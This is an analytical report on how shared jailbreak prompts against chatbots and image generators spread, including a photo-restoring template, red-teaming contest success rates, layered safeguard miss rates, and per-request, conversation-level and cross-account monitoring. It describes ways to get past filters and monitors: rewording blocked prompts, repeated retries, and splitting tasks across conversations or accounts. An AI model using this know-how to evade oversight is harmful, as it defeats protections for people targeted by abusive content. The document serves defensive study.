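Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, use the same data to argue that an update to ChatGPT in June 2023 reversed the growth in shared jailbreaks. The tests cast doubt on this, because the June model was almost as easy to break as the March one. OpenAI may have made changes to the ChatGPT product that weren't in the tested version. But Jailbreak Chat, the voting site that supplied some of the data, stopped adding prompts after May, which would by itself make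 the count of new ones fall.

Piet and colleagues used archived copies of that site to track how its users' votes changed during 2023. One prompt after another rose to the top and was then replaced. They used the votes to simulate daily use, assuming that half of users pick the prompt with the most votes and half pick the one gaining votes fastest. The resulting waves of use are plausible, but they partly reflect that assumption. The researchers also dropped each prompt's history before its most popular day, so their data can't show how long a prompt took to catch on.

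New jailbreaks replaced old ones fairly gradually. A detector that Piet and colleagues trained on the first month's prompts missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The new jailbreaks evidently resembled the old ones enough for the detector to catch most of them.

It isn't clear that the replacements were any cleverer. The jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' collection got longer over the year, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released new versions, but longer prompts didn't work significantly better. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo (2025) analysed more than 2 million real conversations and found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary chats. The attempts didn't become more complex or toxic over time, and the models' replies became less toxic. This counts against a general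 escalation in what people ask chatbots for, but small groups could still have escalated without noticeably changing the average over millions of conversations.

Nearly all the evidence on how long shared prompts last comes from 2023, and later studies mostly reanalyse it. Lifespans may be quite different now, because the places where people share prompts have changed. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that many members were moving to Discord servers, where researchers have more trouble following them.

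### The missing picture

In 2026, one technique went through most of this cycle in a couple of months. Gangwar (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel*, traces it to an X post by a user called Kris Kashtanova. If someone asked ChatGPT to restore a photo but didn't attach one, it sometimes invented a strange picture instead of pointing out the mistake. Other people tried the template and replied with their own results, many of them scary.

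The template didn't work equally well on every chatbot. When Gangwar tried it on ChatGPT, the chatbot correctly responded that there was no photo, and it produced disturbing pictures only after a small change to the request. Gemini handled the changed request properly but responded to the original with a series of odd pictures. Most were harmless, but one was bad enough that Gangwar's site decided not to publish it.

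Up to this point it was an ordinary public trend, with an audience and plenty of copying, and people mostly wanted something creepy rather than something forbidden. The documented step into prohibited material came from professional researchers rather than users competing with each other. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, examined the template in early May, a month before Gangwar wrote about it. Its report, *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, says that changing a word or two was enough to get images of graphic and sexual violence, although the researchers hadn't asked for those subjects. Other users may have stumbled on the same change, since the template was public and the change was small, but nobody has shown that they did.

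Mindgard alerted OpenAI in May and got an automated reply. After the BBC asked about the problem in June, OpenAI announced "additional safeguards against this type of prompt", according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. The researchers told the BBC that further small changes to the prompt still produced disturbing pictures. Mindgard suspects that OpenAI had only added a simple filter for the prompt. It can't see inside OpenAI's systems, and it sells the kind of testing that finds such gaps, but its guess fits what happened in 2023, when slightly reworded versions of well-known jailbreaks got past a block on the originals.

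Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) describes a similar case from earlier in the year. In February, Mindgard published a different method, for making nude images and putting public figures' faces on them. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard altered the prompt and got the method to work again.

The picture-restoring prompt also worked on other models, including Grok. When Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) tested it in July, Grok repeatedly refused. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed, and showed the reporters a video of the prompt working. Both accounts can be true, because image models involve chance and the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a picture on the next. Mindgard didn't say how many attempts it needed, which matters because a prompt that works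 one time in three is a much bigger problem than one that works one time in three hundred.

### The chance of at least one success

The formula for the chance that a growing crowd contains someone extreme also works for repeated attempts. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of getting past a safeguard and no attempt affects any other, the chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance *P* of at least one success is therefore:

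*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p* is 0.001, or one in a thousand, a person who makes five attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5%. If 200 people make five attempts each, there are 1,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real model. The table adds a safeguard that is ten times harder to beat:

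| People making five attempts each | Total attempts | Chance of a success if *p* = 0.001 | Chance of a success if *p* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

A safeguard that cuts each attempt's chance of success to a tenth offsets a tenfold increase in the size of the crowd. A company that tests a model with a few hundred attempts can easily miss a weakness that people in a popular thread will find in an afternoon.

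One person who makes 1,000 attempts, or writes a program to make them, has the same 63% chance as the group. The group only reduces the work each member has to do. Each of the 200 people still has only a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and on average just one of the 1,000 attempts works, so most members gain nothing unless someone shares what worked.

### Copies are not fresh attempts

Real attempts in a thread depend on one another, and this can push the odds in either direction.

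Before anyone has succeeded, copying wastes attempts. Take an extreme case in which a prompt either always works or never does, and one prompt in a thousand works. If 200 people make five attempts each and every attempt uses a different prompt, they have a 63% chance of finding one that works. If they share ten prompts, the chance is about 1%, and if they all use the same prompt, it is 0.1%. Counting attempts therefore greatly overstates the threat from a crowd that keeps pasting the same template.

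After one person succeeds, copying can greatly increase the number of others who do. If one person in a group of 200 finds a prompt that works half the time and posts it, and the other 199 each try it five times, each of them has a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5^5), so about 193 of them would succeed. Without sharing, the expected number of successful people in the whole group was one.

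People also differ in skill. Suppose that 199 members have no chance of success and one expert succeeds in a fifth of attempts. The average chance per attempt is still one in a thousand, and if each member makes five attempts, the group's chance of at least one success is 67%, almost the same as before. But removing the expert before they succeed would reduce that chance to zero, whereas removing one of 200 equally skilled people would hardly change it.

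The chance that an attempt succeeds can also change over time. It rises when people learn from failures, as the 4chan users could when Microsoft's image generator showed a different message for each of its two filters. Once the company notices what people are doing and blocks the prompt, the chance falls.

How often a copied prompt works depends heavily on the model. In 2023, the best prompts that Shen and colleagues tested had been written for ChatGPT but also worked more than 90% of the time on four other models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), found much lower rates on some newer models. Its researchers replayed attacks on models other than the ones they were first found on:

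| Model | Replays | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 150 | 4 | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 150 | 11 | 7.3% |
| Gemini | 72 | 29 | 40.3% |

Each model faced a different set of attacks, so the table isn't a fair ranking, but it does show that a prompt that works on one model can be nearly useless on another. Even with a 2.7% success rate, at least one success is likely if hundreds of people try the prompt and their attempts are at least partly independent.

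### Competitions that count the attempts

People mostly post their successes, so nobody outside a company can count the failed attempts behind a forum thread. Organisers of sanctioned red-teaming competitions can count the failures in their own events because they log every attempt. They invite people to attack AI models so that developers can find and fix weaknesses.

A large early contest to make chatbots break their rules took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* reports that about 2,200 people took on 21 challenges against eight models, and that 2,702 conversations, or 15.5%, succeeded. Some challenges only required getting a model to state something false, such as a figure for Florida's economy in the year 2500, so this isn't a jailbreak rate in the usual sense. In 580 attempts, players used a well-known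 phrase telling the model to disregard its instructions, but this worn-out technique never worked.

Later competitions have concentrated on AI agents. Many of the attacks are indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the largest of these competitions with published totals. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a smaller competition with 13 models.

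| Competition | Participants | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON, 2023 | About 2,200 | About 17,400 conversations | 2,702 | 15.5% |
| Agent Red Teaming Challenge, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | Over 62,000 | About 3.4% |
| Indirect prompt injection competition, results published in 2026 | 464 | 271,588 chats | 8,648 | 3.2% |

The falling rates don't prove that models became safer, because the tasks differed and so did what counted as an attempt. In the indirect injection competition, participants could practise before submitting an attack, and they submitted 67,634. Their success rate per submission was 12.8%, four times the rate per chat.

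Participants in the 2025 challenge made about 900 attempts each on average, compared with about eight conversations each at DEF CON. All 22 models in the challenge eventually broke every rule that participants targeted, though with 1.8 million attempts, even a one-in-100,000 chance would be expected to produce 18 successes. The more worrying result comes from a set of attacks the researchers took from the challenge for further testing. These got models to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios with a single try, and in close to 100% with ten tries for most models. The attacks also worked on models that hadn't been in the competition. Starting with tested attacks is far easier than starting from nothing, and a forum that saves its best prompts has a similar collection, if a less carefully chosen one.

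An average can also hide big differences between tasks. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 217 active players and 11 challenges. About 98% of the players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Players had time for many attempts, so most of them needed more than patience to get past the final safeguards. The simple formula gives every attempt some chance of success, but a person who doesn't understand a layered defence may have none.

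These competitions resemble a filter contest on 4chan, except that organisers decide in advance what counts as a success, so a player who has met the target gains nothing by producing something worse. The targets are also typically staged, such as getting an agent to leak data in a test scenario, and the competitions don't leave fake nudes of real women online.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a looser event, a NIST pilot open to any adult living in the United States. Its 457 participants tried to get as many rule-breaking outputs as possible from three models. Rewarding quantity makes the pilot more like an abusive game, but it still lacks the steady escalation towards more extreme material.

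Prizes probably change how people share attacks. Gray Swan, which hosted the indirect injection competition, has run similar contests repeatedly since late 2025, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week public contest with large prizes that several AI companies are sponsoring. Someone competing for money has good reason to keep a working attack private until they submit it, whereas 4chan users earn praise partly by posting their prompts. Attempts in a prize competition may therefore be closer to the independent attempts in the formula, while forum users come up with fewer new ideas but reuse each one that works much more.

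Winning attacks in a competition also go to the organisers, and often to the developers who sponsored the event, who can fix the weakness before the details are published, whereas those in a forum thread go to the next player. Even responsible disclosure carries some risk, since a report that quotes a working prompt gives every reader a copy. Chen and colleagues suggest testing whether a description of the technique, without its full text, would be enough for defenders. The BBC took a similar approach when it reported on Mindgard's findings but withheld the wording. By then, however, the original template had been on X for weeks, and anyone who wanted to build on it needed to change only a word or two.

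## What checking one request at a time can and cannot catch

A filter that judges one request at a time can block a request to undress a stranger, because that request breaks the rules no matter who else is making it. The filter lacks the evidence it needs only when that evidence is in earlier turns of the conversation or in other people's accounts. Much of the abuse in the recorded cases was plain enough for such a filter to stop, which limits how much of it we can blame on checking one request at a time.

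### From a prompt to a failure rate

A request for a prohibited picture can fail at several points. The chatbot may refuse because its developer trained it to. An input classifier, a separate model that sorts requests into allowed and prohibited, may block the prompt or the uploaded photo. If the image model does make a picture, an output classifier checks it before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes all these layers, plus a joint check of photo and prompt that looks for malicious edits. (A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's risks and test results.)

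Checking the text and photo together matters because the same words can be harmless with one photo and abusive with another. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) paired safe and unsafe photos with three kinds of editing request and tested them on four image editors. The editors' decisions depended much more on the text than on the photo, although the photo counted for more when the content was sexual. Per-request checks can therefore still improve a good deal without memory of earlier requests.

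To measure a system like this, a developer writes a fixed set of prompts that ask for prohibited output, runs them and counts the results. The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the system declines. The attack-success rate is the share that gets prohibited output through to the user. The two rates needn't add up to 100%, because a model can also answer a prompt with something harmless.

For its *System Card* (2026) on ChatGPT Images 2.0, the previous version, OpenAI generated pictures from adversarial prompts, used another model to decide which pictures broke the rules, and worked out what each layer would have caught. It did this for the standard mode and for a "thinking" mode that reasons before drawing.

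| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 | 464 |
| Violations that at least one layer caught | 658 | 406 |
| Violations that both layers missed | 27 | 58 |
| Misses as a share of violations | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Misses as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

The filters missed a much larger share of the violations in thinking mode, but the final failure rate was about the same because the model drew fewer pictures that broke the rules in the first place. The final rate alone doesn't show how much of the protection came from the model and how much from the filters.

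Adding layers also helps less than it would if each check's misses were independent. In standard mode, the image check alone missed 87 violations and the prompt check alone missed 156. If the misses were independent, both checks would have missed about 20 of the same pictures (87 × 156 ÷ 685). They missed 27, so a request that gets past one check is somewhat more likely than average to get past the other.

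Small test sets make the rates uncertain too. For sexual content, OpenAI's newer card gives a failure rate of 0.52% for one version of Images 2.5, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0 on the same prompts. Those percentages fit one failure and four failures, respectively, in a set of 193 prompts. OpenAI says none of the improvements in this measure is statistically significant. With one failure in 193, the true rate on such prompts could be almost 3%.

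### Where the evidence lies

Let *x* stand for one request, including the prompt, any attached photo and the output. Per-request evaluation gives *x* a score *f*(*x*) between 0 and 1 and blocks it if the score reaches a threshold *τ*. Conversation-level evaluation scores a sequence, *g*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), so the score can reflect everything up to the current turn *t*. Cross-account monitoring scores a set *S* of requests from different people, *h*(*S*).

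| Case | What does the harm | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-request harm | One output | A nude edit of a stranger's photo | A better *f* |
| Conversation-level harm | A sequence of turns | Small edits that add up to a sexual picture | *g* |
| Cross-account harm | Requests from many people | Hundreds of borderline pictures of one woman | *h* |

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal definition of conversation-level harm. The conversation as a whole must break the rules, and every turn must score below *τ* when judged alone, but a score that uses the history must reach its own threshold *θ*:

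max *f*(*x*ᵢ) < *τ*, but max *g*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) ≥ *θ*

This definition depends on how good the classifier *f* is. If *f* is poor, many conversations will seem harmful only as a sequence, even though a better classifier would have found the harm in one of the turns.

### Five edits that each pass

Suppose a system blocks any request that scores 0.7 or more. A user uploads a photo of a woman and asks for five changes, one at a time, to her clothes, her pose and the setting. No request scores above 0.40. A simple way to combine the scores is to treat each score *f*(*x*ᵢ) as the probability that the request is a real violation and calculate the chance that at least one is, which is 1 − (1 − *f*(*x*₁)) × … × (1 − *f*(*x*ₜ)).

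| Edit | Score by itself | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Per-request evaluation allows all five edits, while the combined score blocks the fourth. But this formula would not work in practice, because it would block harmless conversations for being long. Twelve innocent messages that each score 0.1 would reach a combined score of 0.72. A real monitor has to assess the conversation as a whole, which is much harder than combining scores.

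For pictures, an easier solution is often to run an output classifier on the finished picture. Each edit starts from the previous result, so the fifth picture contains all five changes, and the classifier can catch harm that wasn't apparent in any of the five mild requests. Some of the incremental editing that the Delft researchers saw in Grok may therefore be detectable from a single request and its output. This doesn't work for text when someone asks five harmless questions whose answers together make up prohibited instructions, because no single reply contains the full instructions.

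The conversation still matters for pictures when it contains facts that the picture can't show. A swimsuit edit looks the same whether the person in it is the user or a colleague who objected. When a Reuters reporter told Grok that the man in a photo would not want a bikini picture, that earlier message showed that the request was abusive.

### Three hundred accounts that each pass

Now suppose 300 people each ask for two swimsuit pictures of the same woman, from a service that allows such pictures. Every request scores 0.40. Each person's combined score is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64, which is also below 0.7. Every request and every conversation therefore passes, and the service produces 600 pictures of her.

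Only a comparison of accounts shows that something is wrong. If she is a private person who normally appears in requests from one or two accounts, 300 accounts is clearly abnormal, but it may mean very little if she is an actress whose film opened that night.

In this example the harm comes from the requests taken together, because 600 pictures can humiliate someone in a way that one might not. In other cases each request is already harmful, and only the evidence of a shared effort is spread across many requests. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list to flag abusive or manipulative messages to chatbots, and found that 37.4% of the flagged messages were exact copies of earlier ones. The 6,403 messages flagged as jailbreak attempts contained only 2,199 different texts, and one version of the DAN prompt appeared 191 times. Some of these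 copies may come from one person pasting the same text again. A filter that checks one message at a time can learn to block DAN from its wording, but it can't detect that a new template has begun to spread.

In a public thread, an escalation can be spread across several accounts. One stranger asked Grok to put Maddie, the student, in a bikini, and another asked for something skimpier. A monitor that kept a separate history for each account would have missed the progression, while one that kept a history for each thread would have had both requests.

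### Rare failures add up

If people make a million prohibited requests, a system that fails on 0.1% of them will produce 1,000 prohibited outputs on average. This average is the number of requests times the failure rate (*N* × *p*), so it is the same whether the requests come from one person or a million.

The same arithmetic applies to X, where The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. If every one had come from a prohibited request and xAI's safeguards had failed only 0.1% of the time, about 1,800 would have appeared. That is a thousandth of the actual number, though still enough to hurt many people.

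Applying the rate to a crowd also assumes that the mix of requests stays the same. Once people start copying a prompt that works, the failure rate measured on a fixed test set can go from accurate to far too low within days, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Monitors that use the conversation

Researchers have built several monitors that take earlier turns into account, and two studies make it possible to see how much the history adds.

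Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, assembled about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. In some of them, the user split a harmful task into three to thirteen innocent-looking requests. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) ran one detector twice on a set of multi-turn conversations, first on each user message alone and then on all the user's messages so far.

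| | Current message alone | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Split-up tasks caught (Pramod and colleagues) | 78% | 94% |
| Harmful conversations caught (contrastive detector) | 94% | 96% |
| Harmless conversations flagged (contrastive detector) | 51% | 22% |

The contrastive detector's percentages are consistent with a test set of 224 conversations, 142 harmful and 82 harmless. If that was the test set, seeing the history helped the detector find only three more harmful conversations, but cut its false alarms from 42 to 18. In this test, history mostly helped the detector recognise that an odd-sounding message was innocent. Even so, a monitor that flags about a fifth of harmless conversations would be hard to run on a public service.

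In the Oxford benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, seeing the history helped monitors find attacks. But a monitor that looked only at the agent's latest message still caught 78% of tasks split up to avoid such checks. The pieces of an attack often look more suspicious than the attacker intends, especially once the agent starts to act on them.

The monitors were much worse at timing. The best one raised its first flag between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task in only about half the attacks. Most other flags came too early, often on preparation that did no direct harm. With most underlying models, the monitors that focused on the agent's actions also flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A single AI model wrote all the agents' messages in the benchmark, so real conversations could give different results.

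Mishra and colleagues trained a small monitor on artificial conversations and tested it on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary chat, was 0.919. Two existing safety models that read the whole conversation got 0.695 and 0.997. The attacks and the ordinary chats came from different collections, so differences in subject or style may have made them easier to tell apart.

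The study also found a flaw in CoSafe, an older dataset. The version the researchers examined contrasts gradual attacks, which all have three user turns, with direct attacks, which all have one. A program that just counted turns could therefore tell them apart perfectly.

*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) reports the lowest false-alarm rate of the four studies. Its method combines the riskiest turn in a conversation with suspicious wording patterns that build up over the other turns. It caught 534 of 588 attacks (90.8%) and wrongly flagged 121 of 10,066 harmless conversations (1.2%). The false alarms included role-play and stories about authority figures.

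About 82% of the conversations it flagged were attacks, but that figure depends on how common attacks are. They made up 5.5% of the test set. Suppose instead that a service has a million conversations and one in a thousand is an attack:

- Attacks caught: 1,000 × 90.8% = 908
- False alarms: 999,000 × 1.2% ≈ 12,000

Only about 7% of the flagged conversations would then be attacks. A company could send all the flagged conversations to a slower check, but automatically banning the users would annoy many people.

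All four studies deal with text from one user at a time. They give good reason to think conversation-level evaluation helps against split-up tasks, but they provide little evidence about image editing and none about groups.

### What developers test

System cards from September 2026 show that developers of text models now test much more than single requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, starts with single harmful requests in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of them without added instructions, and to 99.53% on Anthropic's website, where safety instructions accompany each conversation.

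Anthropic also has another model play a user who gradually steers a conversation towards something harmful, and measures the share of conversations in which Claude behaves well throughout. For hacking tasks, an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model. It is told when a safeguard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. This is closer to what people on a forum do than any fixed list of prompts is.

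Results for single requests and for conversations can also change independently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor. In long conversations, the newer model did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations, so a single-request score is a poor substitute for testing conversations.

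OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks and a separate test with attackers that adapt over several turns. The model succeeds in the second test only if it withstands all *n* attempts, which is the right way to score a defence that people can attack repeatedly. OpenAI also tests conversations about violence and self-harm in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. These tests include a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations.

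| Test | ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long conversations | None reported | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated attempts by an attacker that adapts | None reported | Yes | Yes, for hacking |
| Groups of users who share results | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The table covers the cards' tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks. The gap for image generators is surprising because they were at the centre of the 4chan contests and the trend on X. OpenAI may well test long editing sessions without publishing the results, and it says it monitors image use after release. But the published failure rates cover only fixed prompts, so they don't measure how often the system fails when someone keeps editing the same photo.

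None of these tests simulates a group. The closest is outside testing of Fable 5.1 by a company called Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours trying to make the model produce working attacks on known software flaws. In ten sessions, the testers split the job into requests that Anthropic's rules allow. Six sessions failed, and the other four produced a working attack only with help from a weaker model. In one session, the testers had Fable 5.1 write some components in separate, fresh conversations.

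That last method would get around a monitor that checks each conversation separately. A company can respond by linking one user's conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company's safeguards against hacking now take more account of context from other conversations, and that the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. These measures should help against one persistent person. But if several people each asked for one component from their own accounts, each account might look harmless.

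Anthropic considers one feature of group behaviour when it rates how serious a jailbreak is. One of its four criteria is how easily an attacker could get the technique, so a prompt on a public forum would rate as more serious than the same prompt in a researcher's notes.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing before release will never find every problem, so companies should keep logs that reveal attacks on systems already in use. The warning signs it lists include gradual drift in a conversation and repeated attempts to get past refusals. It is a position paper with no detection results, but both signs would help detect escalation by one user.

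### How much of the abuse needed more than a better filter?

There is a strong case that per-request evaluation was not to blame on X, where plain requests to undress women often worked. A working single-request filter would have stopped most of this, whether the users were competing, copying one another or acting alone. Any filter should have blocked the sexualised images of children, however many people were asking for them.

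The Delft researchers could recognise all 1,526 confirmed cases by reviewing one conversation at a time, which seems to support this view. But they were looking for explicit requests for intimate images. That method couldn't find a set of pictures that seem acceptable individually but amount to harassment together, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such sets are.

In the Taylor Swift contest, too, the harm was mostly detectable in single requests. An explicit fake of a real woman breaks the rules by itself, and Microsoft closed the known workarounds by tightening a filter. The group mattered because it found workarounds quickly and shared them widely. Comparing accounts might have alerted Microsoft sooner, but the lasting fix would still have been a better filter. Neither checking single requests nor comparing accounts is possible on forums where producers run open-weight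 models at home.

The failure of safety checks to detect collective escalation therefore doesn't explain most of the abuse we know about. But checking one request at a time can't detect a pile-on made of individually acceptable pictures, or show that a new template is spreading. Nobody has published an estimate of how much harm either causes.

Companies can also reduce the first problem by changing their rules. When X banned edits that put real people in revealing clothing, a swimsuit picture of a stranger became a violation by itself, so nobody had to count how many other people had asked for one. But such a rule also stops people from editing their own holiday photos.

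Comparing accounts should become more useful as filters improve, because rare failures and borderline requests will make up more of what still gets through. It would have added little on X in January 2026, because anyone who opened the site could already see that thousands of people were using Grok to undress women.

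## Finding escalation from patterns across accounts

To find an escalation game in its logs, a company needs traces that a group leaves and a lone user doesn't. Six are worth computing, though each can have an innocent cause. They rely mostly on records that an AI service already has, such as prompts, outputs, refusals and timestamps.

| Signal | How to compute it | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
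| Sudden growth | Compare today's count of one type of request with its recent average and normal variation | A new feature |
| Near-identical templates | Count the accounts whose prompts share most of their wording | A popular tutorial |
| One target | Count the accounts that ask for pictures of the same person within a day | A film premiere |
| Retries after refusal | Measure how often a close variant follows a refusal, from the same account or another | A filter that blocks ordinary requests |
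| Rising severity | Rate the outputs in a thread and test whether later ones are more extreme | Chance |
| A shared link | Count new visitors who arrive from the same page and then make similar requests | A news story about the tool |

### How the signals work

Software can find templates by comparing the words in two prompts. A common measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words the prompts share by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose one person asks for a cat as a knight on a dragon, and another asks for a dog as a knight on a dragon. If the software ignores small words like "a" and "on", the prompts share two of four words, "knight" and "dragon", so they score 0.5. If two prompts have *n* words each, not counting the small ones, and differ in only one, they score (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which exceeds 0.75 only when *n* is at least eight.

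*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) applied a word-overlap cut-off of 0.75 to about 15,300 instructions that people had planted in web pages to mislead AI models. The instructions came from 363 templates, and 54 templates covered 95% of the cases. People who type requests into a chatbot may copy less. A high cut-off also works much better for long role-play prompts than for short commands. This is partly an advantage, because shared wording in a short command is weak evidence of copying.

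To catch reworded prompts, software can compare their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so two prompts can have similar embeddings even if they share few words.

Counting the accounts that target one person is harder, because the software has to recognise the person. Names work only for famous people, and even then imperfectly. Fontana and colleagues checked the names their AI model had given to people in Grok's pictures and found that about 85% were right. Most requests on the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied were for people who weren't celebrities, so counting famous names would have missed most targets. A company can instead match faces or look for copies of the same uploaded photo. On X, it's easier to count the accounts that call on Grok under the same post.

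Photos can also act as templates. Fontana and colleagues found that users who wanted a particular costume typically attached a picture of it along with a picture of the target. If the same costume picture turns up in requests from fifty accounts, those people probably got it from one another or from the same source.

Retries from other accounts after a refusal need to be compared with similar requests after a success. Suppose another account sends a close variant within an hour of 30% of refusals. If the same thing happens after 28% of successful requests, the request is just popular. If it happens after only 5% of them, people are probably passing the refused prompt around. Only the company can run this test, since outsiders rarely see refusals.

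Severity is the signal closest to the definition of an escalation game, but it is probably the least reliable. If a thread has five outputs with five different ratings, there is a 1 in 120 chance that they appear in rising order, so among 100,000 such threads with no escalation, about 830 would still climb at every step. Raters also disagree. Three of the Delft researchers judged whether Grok had complied with requests for intimate imagery in 200 conversations, and their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. They differed over whether a picture was intimate and whether an edit had made it more explicit. A ten-point severity scale would leave more room for disagreement than this yes-or-no question did.

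A shared link can show where a group of users came from. The 4chan threads about political images linked directly to Microsoft's generator, so Microsoft could in principle have seen visitors arriving from there. But browsers and apps often don't pass on the address of the previous page, and there is no link to trace when someone copies a prompt by hand.

### The burst in Grok's images

The totals that Conger and colleagues published for Grok show how a growth alarm works:

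- 22 to 30 December: 311,762 ÷ 9 ≈ 34,600 images a day
- 31 December to 8 January: 4.4 million ÷ 9 ≈ 489,000 images a day

A common burst score is *z* = (*x* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *x* is the new count, *μ* the normal average and *σ* the normal day-to-day variation. If every image were an independent event, *σ* would be about √34,600, or 186, and the score would be over 2,400. A score that high mainly shows that the assumption is wrong, since people use a chatbot more on some days than others and copy each other.

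The nine-day totals don't show how much the number of images varied from day to day. If that variation were 30% of the average, or about 10,400 images, the score would be 44. An alarm set at three times the variation above the average would go off at about 66,000 images a day, less than twice the normal level, so X could easily have noticed the increase.

X would have learned from the alarm only that people were making more pictures, though. The editing tool was new, and X's head of product said on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. More traffic means more images of every kind, so X would also need to track the share that are sexualised.

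That share might not have set off an alarm. In Bouchaud's sample, which mostly covers days before the surge, about half the images already showed people in minimal attire. Counts at the peak used other definitions and don't show a clear rise. The volume rose sharply while the share may have barely changed, so a company needs to watch both and act on a share that is already far too high, even if it isn't rising. Growth alarms also miss a game that builds up slowly, because each week's activity becomes part of the baseline for the next.

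### Clio and human review

Anthropic built an early tool for finding patterns that nobody had thought to look for. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into embeddings and sorts them into clusters of similar ones.
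3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. The software arranges the clusters into broader groups, which an analyst can explore on a map.

In a test on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics the researchers knew, Clio put 94% in the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Staff investigated, decided that the accounts were coordinated, and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues, who attribute the activity to automated accounts, say that Anthropic generally doesn't ban people for a single violation of its rule against explicit content, and that coordination was the reason for the removals. If hundreds of strangers had copied the prompt from a forum, the cluster might have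 looked much the same, but the grounds for a ban would have been weaker.

Anthropic had good reason for its rule against automatic enforcement based on clusters alone, because the summaries can misread slang or sarcasm and a cluster can include people who did nothing wrong. A few authorised staff members reviewed the conversations in a suspicious cluster before anyone lost an account.

Clio can also miss a small group, because it finds patterns that recur across many conversations. It can't establish what users intend, and a search that finds no escalation doesn't prove there was none. It works on a sample of past conversations, so it can help with an investigation but is too slow to stop the next request.

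Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only cluster descriptions and counts. When the tool reveals misuse, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its safety team.

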